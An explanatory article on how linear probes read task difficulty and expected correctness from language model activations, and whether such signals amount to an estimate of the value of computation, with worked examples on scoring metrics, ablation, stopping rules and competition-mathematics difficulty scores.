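# What language models encode about task difficulty and their own expected correctness, and whether it amounts to an estimate of the value of computation

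## How activations are probed and what a successful probe shows

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one fragment at a time. While processing a question, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that never appear in its output. Probing applies fairly simple statistics to these numbers, and can predict a good deal about how hard people find the question, whether the model's answer will be right, and how much the model will write before giving it. This is useful partly because longer thinking costs money and often, but not always, improves the answer. A cheap way to predict when longer thinking is worth the money would have to estimate the value of computation, which is the improvement that a given amount of further thinking would bring, minus its cost. Probes may estimate this value or only quantities that correlate with it, and telling which requires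 understanding what a probe measures.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments. For example, a common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model converts each number to a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

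Every layer does two things. An attention module brings information from earlier tokens into the vector at each position, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Then a small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both add their results to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling, as

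$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. A model with 28 layers that processes a 100-token question produces 2,800 of them. For predictions made before the model answers, the useful ones sit at the very end of the prompt. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so an activation in the middle of the question carries nothing about the words that come after it.

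An ordinary chat model starts its response immediately, while a reasoning model has been further trained to write a trace of intermediate working first. The trace can be very long. One set of experiments capped a mathematics model without a trace at 3,000 tokens and allowed a reasoning model 131,072. Reasoning length, the number of tokens before the final answer, therefore accounts for a large part of the computation used on a hard question. The trace also gives researchers more places to probe, since each of its tokens has its own activations.

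### One probe from start to finish

A linear probe is a linear formula from an activation to a prediction,

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $g$ does nothing if the target is a number and squashes the result into a probability if the target is a yes or no. Researchers fit $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples and leave the language model itself frozen. A non-linear probe, usually a small MLP, puts one or more hidden layers between $h$ and the prediction. Keller and Eisenmann point out that neuroscientists do much the same with brain scans, except that each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while every number inside a language model is open to exact inspection.

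One example is a probe from *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), which reports the experiments with the two token limits. The model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters and specialized training in mathematics. The roughly 4,000 problems come from the AMC, a competition for secondary school students.

The problems need labels first. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, it may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, so the natural label is a success rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues sample $K$ complete answers, called rollouts, and take the fraction that match the known solution:

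$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer}_k = y^*].$$

If 35 of 50 rollouts are correct, the label is 0.7. This label is an estimate with a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/K}$, where $s$ is the model's true success rate on the problem and $K$ is the number of rollouts. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the standard error is 0.07 with fifty rollouts and 0.22 with five. Lugoloobi and colleagues used fifty for the small Qwen models but only five for GPT-OSS-20B, a larger reasoning model that costs more to run. No probe can predict sampling noise, so the noise in labels from five rollouts limits the score of even a perfect probe. The researchers also made yes/no labels, such as whether the most common answer among five rollouts was right.

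Next they run each question through the model once, without generating any text, and store the activations at every layer for the last few tokens of the prompt. These tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. They are the same for every question, so any difference between two questions' activations at the same layer and token must come from the text before that token.

Then comes the fit. For success rates the method is ridge regression, which looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

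$$\sum_i (\hat{s}_i - w \cdot h_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The second term penalises large weights. Some such penalty is necessary because each activation holds thousands of numbers and the training set has only 640 problems. Without it, the probe could fit the training labels perfectly but fail to predict the labels of new problems. For yes/no labels, the equivalent method is logistic regression with the same penalty.

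Nobody knows beforehand which layer, position and $\alpha$ will work best, so Lugoloobi and colleagues try every combination, roughly a thousand for a model of this size, and keep the probe that does best on 160 validation problems. The best of so many scores is usually a little too high because of luck. They therefore test the chosen probe only once, on 2,975 problems not used for fitting or selection. With the majority-answer label, the chosen probe used layer 22 and had an AUROC of 0.88 on validation and 0.85 on the test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

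That drop is small, but scores can fall much further on small test sets. On the AIME, a harder competition with a test set of thirty problems, the probe's score for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting fell from 0.76 to 0.29. The 0.29 is weak evidence because the model solves about 96 per cent of AIME problems at that setting, so the thirty probably included only one or two failures, and the score depends entirely on where the probe ranked them.

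### Three ways to score a prediction

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. Suppose a model's true success rates on four problems are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a probe predicts 0.8, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.2. The probe has the middle two the wrong way round. With $d$ for the difference in rank on each problem and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8.$$

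A perfect ranking gives 1, an unrelated one about 0 and a reversed one −1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a similar measure for yes/no outcomes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two problems the model solves, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three it fails. The probe scores the success higher in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not reward a predictor for always giving the most common answer. If a model solves 90 per cent of its problems, a predictor that always answers "correct" is 90 per cent accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

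A probe is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the model succeeds. If a probe gives ten problems a probability of 0.8 and the model solves eight, the probe is calibrated on those ten. If the model solves five, the probe is overconfident by 0.3. Expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the size of such gaps over groups of predictions. If the overconfident probe also gives ten other problems a probability of 0.3 and the model solves three of them, the gap for that second group is zero and the error over all twenty problems is 0.15.

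Spearman correlation and AUROC depend only on how predictions are ranked, so halving every prediction changes neither measure, even though it ruins calibration. The usual correction is Platt scaling, which converts scores to probabilities with a fitted S-shaped curve and normally preserves their order. Lugoloobi and colleagues fit the curve on the validation problems. A good ranking is not enough to weigh an expected improvement against the computation it requires, because that comparison needs calibrated probabilities.

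### Decodable, specific to the model, used by the model

If a probe for success scores 0.85 on new problems, we can conclude that information about success can be decoded from the activations. We need further evidence to conclude that this information is about the particular model rather than the question, and separate evidence to conclude that the model uses it, for example to decide how long to reason.

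A probe's accuracy can depend on its own capacity to learn a task as well as on the information in the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same types of probe on a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which tag went with which word. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, while an MLP probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The gap, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP, so much of the MLP's accuracy on the real tags could come from the probe itself rather than from ELMo's activations.

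This is the main reason for preferring linear probes, but they can miss concepts that are encoded nonlinearly. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the idea that some concepts correspond to straight directions in activation space, but also many counterexamples.

Control tasks have drawn criticism too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controlled baselines but objects to giving each word one fixed random tag, because a real word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, says that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. This second limitation matters more for studying difficulty, which is a property of a whole problem.

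Later work has adapted the idea by shuffling labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a reasoning trace will work when copied into another run of the model. Activations from early positions in the trace work more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All fifty probes in the main experiments scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

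None of this shows that the information is specific to the model. If a model is poor at geometry and good at algebra, a probe that detects geometry will predict its failures well and beat any shuffled control, but so will a program that searches the question for the word "triangle". Ruling this out requires a question-only baseline, a predictor that gets the text of the problem and nothing from the model under study. Lugoloobi and colleagues use two, the length of the question and TF-IDF, a weighted count of its words, and their probes generally beat both. These baselines are weak, however. A word count can't be used to distinguish a routine geometry problem from a hard one, whereas a second language model given the same question could often do so. A probe that beats a word count shows that the activations hold more than vocabulary. To show that they hold information about this model's own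 chances of success, the probe has to beat a predictor that can judge difficulty well from the question alone.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, since older work found that probes can also recover information that is useless for the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The accuracy was 82.9 per cent when the same network was trained on sentences of mixed tense. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with.

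To find out what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. One way is ablation, which removes the information and looks for a change in behaviour. If $w$ is the direction a probe has found, the edited activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which leaves that probe nothing to go on. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeated this step until no linear probe could recover the property, and did so for six grammatical properties in BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. The starts of phrases were decodable with 85 per cent accuracy, yet removing them left word prediction at 94 per cent, exactly where it had been. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, decodable with 90 per cent accuracy, cut word prediction from 94 per cent to 12. Some of that damage came from the sheer number of directions they deleted,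 585 in all, and deleting as many random ones brought the figure down to 56. The rest is good evidence of use. Across the six properties, how well a probe did had next to no relation to how much the model depended on what it found.

Steering, the opposite intervention, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. The direction may be a probe's weights, or the average activation in one kind of case minus the average in another. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known case, a direction that changes how readily a model refuses requests. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls readout and steering together a strictly stronger test than either alone, since a direction can be perfectly readable and still have no effect on what the model does.

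A probe's direction can also combine features that strongly affect the model's answer with features that have little effect on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer falsely. The study split the probe's direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many small, separately adjustable parts. Only about 12 per cent of the features that weighed most in the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating these shared features flipped the answer between "True" and "False" in up to 27 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random features. The model still gave well-formed answers, so the flips were not caused by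 general damage. But most flips were from "True" to "False", and the answers did not become more accurate.

Interventions can also mislead. An ablation may change nothing because the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn. If steering along a "difficulty" direction makes a model reason for longer, the direction affects the length of reasoning, but it might not represent difficulty.

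Which tests a probe must pass depends on its purpose. A company that only wants to send hard questions to a bigger model needs predictions that hold up on new questions. It doesn't need to know whether the small model uses the information, or whether a good reader could predict as well from the question alone. Showing that a model estimates its own chances of being correct and acts on that estimate requires all the tests.

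These methods require access to a model's internals, which limits the models researchers can study. Companies with closed models usually give outsiders the model's text but not its activations. Open-weight models have public parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them and record or edit their activations. The International AI Safety Report (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, but probing studies seldom use the best open-weight models either. Repeated rollouts take a lot of compute, and Lugoloobi and colleagues used models with 1.5 to about 20 billion parameters. Their results also give a reason for caution about applying these findings to stronger models. As they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, its answers improved, but its success became harder to predict with a linear probe.

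## The value of computation and the quantities mistaken for it

A well-calibrated prediction of success is not enough to determine whether more thinking is worthwhile. A model may be likely to succeed because it already has the answer, in which case the value of computation is low, since further thinking only uses more compute. It may also be likely to succeed because it is one step away from finding the answer, in which case the value of computation is high.

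### Improvement minus cost

The idea comes from programs that play games. A chess program cannot examine every line of play, and Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace to 1968 the proposal that it should choose lines by how much each is likely to improve its eventual move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard definition in 1991. Their reasoner must eventually choose an action, and before that it can run computations that revise its estimates of how good each action is. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the best available action, minus what the computation costs. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write this as

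$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b'] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big] - \mathrm{cost}(c),$$

where $b$ stands for the reasoner's beliefs before computation $c$, $b'$ for its beliefs afterwards and $U(a)$ for how good action $a$ is. Nobody knows $b'$ in advance, so the formula averages over the possible results.

Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning as 0.6 with move A and 0.5 with move B, and a deeper search of B will change that 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Half the time the program will switch to B and have a 0.8 chance of winning. Otherwise it will stay with A at 0.6, so the average is 0.7, a gain of 0.1. If we subtract 0.04 for the computation used, the deeper search has a value of 0.06. Now suppose the search can only change the estimate for B to 0.55 or 0.45. The program will play A either way, so the gain is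 zero and the value is −0.04, even though the estimate for B would be more accurate.

Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the resulting stopping rule, which is to keep taking the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then make the move that looks best. Russell's Othello program, which used this rule, won six games and lost two against a conventional program that searched six moves deep. It examined about 76,000 positions, while the conventional program examined 4.6 million. Eight games are weak evidence about playing strength, but the sixtyfold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

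For a language model, the action is an answer, worth 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The best available action is then worth the model's current correctness, the probability that the answer it would give now is correct. Final correctness is the probability that the answer it will reach if it keeps reasoning is correct. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, write the value of letting a model finish its reasoning as

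$$\text{value} = \Phi - \pi - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[K],$$

where $\Phi$ is final correctness, $\pi$ is current correctness, $K$ is the amount of further computation, here counted in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the price of a token. The price has to be in units of correctness. At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, a thousand further tokens pay for themselves if they raise the probability of a correct answer by one percentage point.

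Whether to continue reasoning can depend on the penalty per token, $\lambda$. *VERS* (2026), a paper on shortening reasoning, reports an experiment in which a model reasoned until its answer settled and then either stopped or continued. Stopping at once and writing an answer lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with continuing, which took 2,388 more tokens. At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ the penalty for those tokens is 2.4 points, so continuing was better by 1.5 points. At twice that $\lambda$ the penalty is 4.8 points, and stopping was better. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) used both values of $\lambda$, among others, to train stopping rules for open reasoning models. The 3.9-point difference has a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 to 7.3 points, and it depends on how the experimenters obtain the current answer. When they returned the settled answer without letting the model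 write one out, stopping lowered accuracy by 13.7 points.

### Valuing the steps that come later

The formula from De Sabbata and colleagues treats every computation as the last one before the reasoner acts. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call this the single-step assumption and show that it is "untenable in general", although an Othello program of theirs still soundly beat a conventional search. A step may be useful only because of the steps that follow it. Suppose a model has a 0.30 chance of being right about a word problem, and each step of work carries a penalty of 0.02. Writing down the correct equation leaves the chance at 0.30, because an equation is not yet an answer. Solving the equation raises the chance to 0.80. Writing the equation has a value of −0.02 on its own, so a reasoner that looks only one step ahead would not write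 it. The two steps together have a value of 0.50 − 0.04 = +0.46.

A multi-step value gives a computation credit for what it makes possible. Let $M(b)$ be the value of the best action under beliefs $b$, and let $V(b)$ be the most that the reasoner can expect from $b$ onwards, after paying for any further computation:

$$V(b) = \max\Big\{M(b),\ \max_c\big(\mathbb{E}[V(b')] - \mathrm{cost}(c)\big)\Big\}.$$

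The one-step value of $c$ is $\mathbb{E}[M(b')] - M(b) - \mathrm{cost}(c)$, and the multi-step value replaces $M(b')$ with $V(b')$. In the example, $V$ after writing the equation is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78, so the multi-step value of writing it is 0.78 − 0.30 − 0.02 = +0.46.

Since stopping is always an option, $V(b')$ is at least $M(b')$, so the multi-step value is at least the one-step value. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule continues computing, the optimal policy does too. If the two disagree about whether to continue, the one-step rule has therefore stopped too early.

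Hay and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much computation is worthwhile. If each computation reduces utility by $c$, the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$. The value of perfect information is the improvement from learning the truth. A model with a current expected correctness of 0.30 can gain at most 0.70, so if each step subtracts 0.04, it should take no more than 17.5 steps on average. This limit applies only to the average. In one of their examples, the best policy can keep computing for any length of time if the results keep cancelling out.

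Researchers use the name "value of computation" for both quantities. *Learning to select computations* (2017), for instance, uses it for the multi-step version and subtracts a penalty for the whole sequence of computations. The formula from Zhou and colleagues differs from both because it measures the value of finishing the trace in the model's usual way, with no option to stop earlier. That value can be negative even when a shorter continuation would be worthwhile. Anyone who claims that a signal estimates the value of computation therefore has to specify which computation they mean.

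Tuisov (2026) points out in *Search as Computation Allocation* that calculating the multi-step value exactly is generally as hard as solving the original problem. A reasoner that did this before each step would use more computation deciding whether to think than thinking, so any practical estimate has to be a shortcut. One kind is an amortised estimate, which a learned function produces directly instead of working it out afresh in each case. A language model could have learned such a function in training, and a probe might then find the function's output in the model's activations.

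### Four problems at one price

The table shows four invented problems. Finishing the reasoning costs 0.04 on each, which is the price of 4,000 tokens at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$.

| Problem | Current correctness | Final correctness | Gain | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already solved | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Repairable | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 | 0.04 | +0.46 |
| Hopeless | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
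| Fragile | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.04 | −0.29 |

More thinking is worthwhile only on the repairable problem. It has the same value on the solved and hopeless problems, although the model nearly always gets the solved one right and the hopeless one wrong. A company that prioritized problems with the lowest current correctness would start with the hopeless one. If it instead chose the problem whose final outcome was most uncertain, it would pick the fragile one, where more thinking does the most harm.

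The gain cannot be larger than 1 minus current correctness. If current correctness is 0.98, the gain is at most 0.02, which is too small to justify more computation, so stopping is right whatever else is true of the problem. A much larger gain is possible when current correctness is 0.02, but that is no reason to expect any improvement. A probe for current correctness can therefore lead to good stopping decisions on a set of mostly easy problems, even if it contains no further information about the gain.

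Ehab and colleagues prove that a threshold on current correctness can do arbitrarily worse than the best stopping rule. Their proof uses two equally common partial traces with the same low current correctness, say 0.01. The first reaches a correct answer after one more token, while the second continues to a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, each additional token carries a penalty of 0.1 (unrealistically high, but it keeps the numbers round), and the second trace runs for nine more tokens. Continuing the first trace then scores 0.9, and continuing the second scores −0.9. A threshold must treat both traces the same way, so it averages 0.01 if it stops both and 0 if it continues both. The best rule continues the first and stops the second, for an average of 0.455. The ratio of the best rule's score to the threshold's grows without limit as the shared correctness approaches zero.

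This is a worst case, and real traces are less extreme. Ehab and colleagues trained a stopping rule to weigh accuracy against length. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 78.1 per cent with 1,325 tokens under this rule, and 76.9 per cent with 2,247 tokens under a threshold on predicted correctness.

The probability of ending with a correct answer is also not enough on its own to decide when a model should stop. Zhou and colleagues prove that this holds even for a perfect running forecast of final correctness. They describe two traces that each have a 50 per cent chance of ending correct, but the current answer is right 75 per cent of the time in the first and 25 per cent in the second. The model should stop on the first trace and continue on the second.

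Their experiments contain real counterparts of the repairable and fragile problems. At 90 points where a small model (1.5 billion parameters) already had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that reported an error and gave a wrong answer instead. The model was then right in 32.2 per cent of cases when made to answer immediately and 93.6 per cent when allowed to continue, a gain of 61 points. Repairs seem to be less common when no wrong answer is inserted. In the *VERS* experiment, continuing gained 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong.

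For fragile problems, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points where the model had a correct answer and continued from each four times. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. Because every point started with a correct answer, accuracy could not rise, so the average does not show that thinking is harmful in general. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. At the 12 points where the original trace had gone on to a wrong answer, only 47.9 per cent of new continuations kept the correct one. Fragile states do exist, but in this model they were rare and confined to a few problems.

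An ideal reasoner would have no fragile problems. Tuisov shows that its gain from computation, before subtracting the resources used, is never negative, because it can always ignore the result and act as it would have done before. A language model has no such guarantee. Its answer follows from whatever it wrote last, so it may replace a good answer with a bad one.

Difficulty and reasoning length are also poor substitutes for the value of computation. A hard problem can be a reason to persist, change approach or give up, depending on what further work is likely to achieve. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people and open-weight reasoning models on visual puzzles. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to get longer traces, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. But the models' traces were about twice as long when the answer was wrong as when it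 was right, while people took slightly less time when they failed. Part of the models' difference arises because harder puzzles cause both long traces and wrong answers, but failed traces were still longer after Wang controlled for the puzzle. Because each model attempted each puzzle only once, that control compares different models on the same puzzle. A long failed attempt may also have been reasonable given what the model could know at the time. Even so, trace length measures how much computation a model used, and on these puzzles the models often used the most when they answered incorrectly.

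Reduction in uncertainty is closer to the value of computation, but it can also mislead. One of Tuisov's examples has two unknowns. The first is a fair coin, and guessing it wrong incurs a loss of 0.01. The second is a fault with a probability of 0.1, and missing it incurs a loss of 1. Looking at the coin gives one bit of information and reduces the expected loss by 0.005. Checking for the fault gives only 0.47 bits but reduces the expected loss by 0.1, twenty times as much. Similarly, a model could become much less uncertain about a side remark in its reasoning without any effect on its answer.

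### The value of another attempt

A model can use more computation by extending its trace or by starting again and producing a fresh answer. The gain from a fresh answer has an exact formula, provided that a checker can recognise a correct answer. Programming problems often come with tests that the program must pass, which can serve as the checker.

Let $p$ be the model's success rate on a problem, and suppose that its attempts are independent. The first $j$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^j$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^j$. The $j$-th attempt therefore adds

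$$\big[1-(1-p)^j\big] - \big[1-(1-p)^{j-1}\big] = p(1-p)^{j-1}.$$

In words, the $j$-th attempt makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the earlier ones fail. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, use this quantity to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. (They print the exponent as $j$, but their own definition gives $j-1$.)

| Success rate $p$ | Added by 1st attempt | Added by 2nd attempt | Added by 10th attempt |
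|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.0167 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0387 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0010 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0196 | almost 0 |

The ranking of the problems changes with the budget. A first attempt adds most to the chance of success on the problem that the model nearly always solves. A second adds most at $p = 0.5$, and adds the same small amount at 0.98 and 0.02. A tenth adds about seventeen times as much at $p = 0.02$ as at $p = 0.5$, where the model has almost certainly solved the problem already. In general, the $j$-th attempt adds most when $p = 1/j$. If an attempt must add at least 0.04 to be worthwhile, a second is well worth planning for at $p = 0.5$, but a tenth is not worth planning for on any problem, because it adds at most 0.0387.

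Small errors in predicted success rates waste more attempts when budgets are large. If a problem is impossible for the model but a probe predicts a success rate of 0.01, a tenth attempt appears to raise the chance of solving it by 0.009, about nine times the true gain for a problem with a success rate of 0.5. In the coding experiments of Damani and colleagues, half of the problems had a success rate of zero. At large budgets, allocating attempts with a trained predictor worked worse than giving every problem the same number. Grouping problems with similar predictions, so that impossible problems shared a budget with unlikely ones, solved this. Small prediction errors like these might barely affect a rank correlation, so allocating attempts with a probe that scores well on it can still waste much of a budget.

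This assumes that the number of attempts is fixed in advance. If the checker runs after each attempt and the model stops at its first success, it makes a tenth attempt only after nine failures, and that attempt then adds $p$ to the chance of success. If $p$ is known to be 0.1 and each attempt uses computation worth 0.04, another attempt has a net value of 0.06 however many have failed. Usually $p$ is unknown, and each failure is evidence that it is low. If all success rates are equally likely initially, the expected success rate after $n$ failures is $1/(n+2)$, which falls to 0.04 after 23 failures, so the model should stop then.

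Without a checker, a second answer adds nothing, because if it differs from the first, nobody can tell which one to keep. A common alternative is to take the majority of three answers. Suppose the success rate is 0.4 and all the model's failed attempts give the same wrong answer. The majority is then correct with probability 0.352, which is worse than a single attempt. With a checker, the same three attempts would succeed with probability 0.784.

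### What a signal has to do to count as an estimate

A signal that estimates the value of computation has to track the gain from continuing even when current correctness is held fixed. Researchers can test this by comparing partial traces with equal current correctness and checking whether the signal is higher where continuing helps more. Over a mixed set of problems, a signal that simply falls as current correctness rises will usually correlate with the gain, because continuing adds little to problems that are already solved. That correlation should disappear among traces with equal current correctness.

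An estimate of the value of computation should also differ by type of computation. For the problem with a success rate of 0.4, two further attempts have high value with a checker and negative value with a majority vote, and a longer trace could have a different value from either. A single number for each question can estimate the value of at most one specified computation.

A change in cost should change the estimate by a predictable amount. If the cost in the table of four problems fell from 0.04 to 0.005, finishing the solved and hopeless problems would become slightly worthwhile, at +0.005 each, while finishing the fragile problem would still not be worthwhile. A signal that predicts improvement well but does not change with the cost is an estimate of the gain. It would still be very useful, since anyone who knows the cost can subtract it.

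Lastly, the signal has to guide how much computation the model uses. Steering and ablation can test this. If researchers raise the signal, the model should think for longer, and if they remove it, the model should get worse at deciding when to stop. Longer thinking alone isn't enough evidence, because a direction that makes a model ramble on every problem would also produce it.

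## Problem difficulty as people experience it

Human difficulty is how hard a problem is for people, which researchers usually estimate from the results of many test-takers. It is a poor substitute for the value of computation, but probes predict it well. At least one method uses such predictions to decide how many answers a model should generate.

### Difficulty scores from test results

The percentage of people who solve a problem depends on who takes the test. According to the AoPS Wiki, roughly the top 6 per cent of students in the AMC 10, a mathematics contest, go on to the AIME. A problem that half of AIME entrants solve is therefore harder than one that half of AMC 10 entrants solve.

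Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, corrects for this by putting people's abilities and problems' difficulties on one scale. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, a collection of problems with difficulty scores, use a version in which a person of ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}},$$

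where $c$ is the chance of guessing the answer. With five options to choose from, $c$ is 0.2. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty then has a 0.6 chance of success, and someone one unit more able has a 0.78 chance. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the results. Ding and colleagues worked from the percentage of entrants who solved each problem. They assumed that each contest attracts equally able entrants every year, and they used a guide from the AoPS community to compare one contest with another.

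The AMC set in *Easy2Hard Bench* has 3,975 problems with difficulty scores from 0 to 1. Despite its name, it also includes problems from the AIME and from the November and February rounds of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The scores depend heavily on the contest. In the published data, an AIME problem that 84 per cent of entrants solved has a score of 0.50, while an AMC 10 problem that 5 per cent solved has a score of 0.29. If we ignore guessing, the AIME problem is harder only if AIME entrants have about a hundred times better odds than AMC 10 entrants of solving the same problem. That difference seems large, even though AIME entrants are a selected group.

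### Probes on sixty models

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) reports on linear probes trained on activations from 60 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The activations came from every layer at the last few tokens of the prompt, for 500 questions from each problem set. The paper evaluates the probes with five-fold cross-validation and reports the layer and token position with the highest average Spearman correlation for each model.

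The best result on the AMC set was 0.88, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training on reasoning traces. The best result on programming problems from the website Codeforces was 0.81. The Codeforces difficulty scores also come from people, through a chess-style rating system that treats each attempt as a game between the programmer and the problem.

Much of the 0.88 correlation could come from telling the contests apart. Among the first sixteen problems in the dataset, the six from the AMC have scores between 0.19 and 0.35, the seven from the AIME and the November HMMT between 0.50 and 0.61, and the three from the February HMMT between 0.72 and 0.95. A predictor that ranked these three groups correctly but gave every problem within a group the same score would have a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Sixteen problems are a small sample, and the groups probably overlap more in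 the full set. The correlation within each contest would be much more informative, but Lugoloobi and Russell do not report it.

Model size made surprisingly little difference on the AMC set. The two models with half a billion parameters that are specialized in programming had correlations of 0.82 and 0.84. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the curve

$$1 - \rho = C N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha$ is 0.045, so a model ten times larger closes only about a tenth of the gap to a perfect correlation. Models this small probably cannot solve most competition problems, which suggests that a model doesn't need to work out a solution, or even be able to, for a probe to predict human difficulty. Results on Codeforces varied more, from 0.52 to 0.81.

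The third set was GSM8K, a collection of primary school word problems, where the best correlation was only 0.58. Its difficulty scores come from language models' results on a public leaderboard. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for other language models, but this is hard to be sure of because the comparison changes the problems as well as the source of the scores. GSM8K has no separate contests to tell apart, and its scores can be very uncertain. One GSM8K example from Ding and colleagues has a score of 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.30, while their four AMC-set examples all have standard deviations below 0.09. The GSM8K scores also partly reflect what people find hard, because Ding and colleagues chose which models to include so that the ranking would agree with people's judgements. Where two problems clearly differed in score,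 the ranking matched the majority of people 94 per cent of the time.

Difficulty scores from language models need not be noisy. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from twelve models, left out one model at a time and found that the estimates stayed stable. This is a fairly weak test, because each new estimate still uses eleven of the twelve models. A fair comparison with human scores would need both kinds of score for the same problems.

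Lugoloobi and Russell also tested how the probes changed during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 competition problems from the MATH collection and saved the model after every step. Its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 64.7 per cent to a peak of 76.2. They then trained new probes on each saved version. The AMC probes predicted difficulty as well as before or better, while the GSM8K probes lost up to half their correlation in early and middle layers. After subtracting the linear trend over training, they found that versions with better AMC probes solved more test problems, while versions with better GSM8K probes solved slightly fewer.

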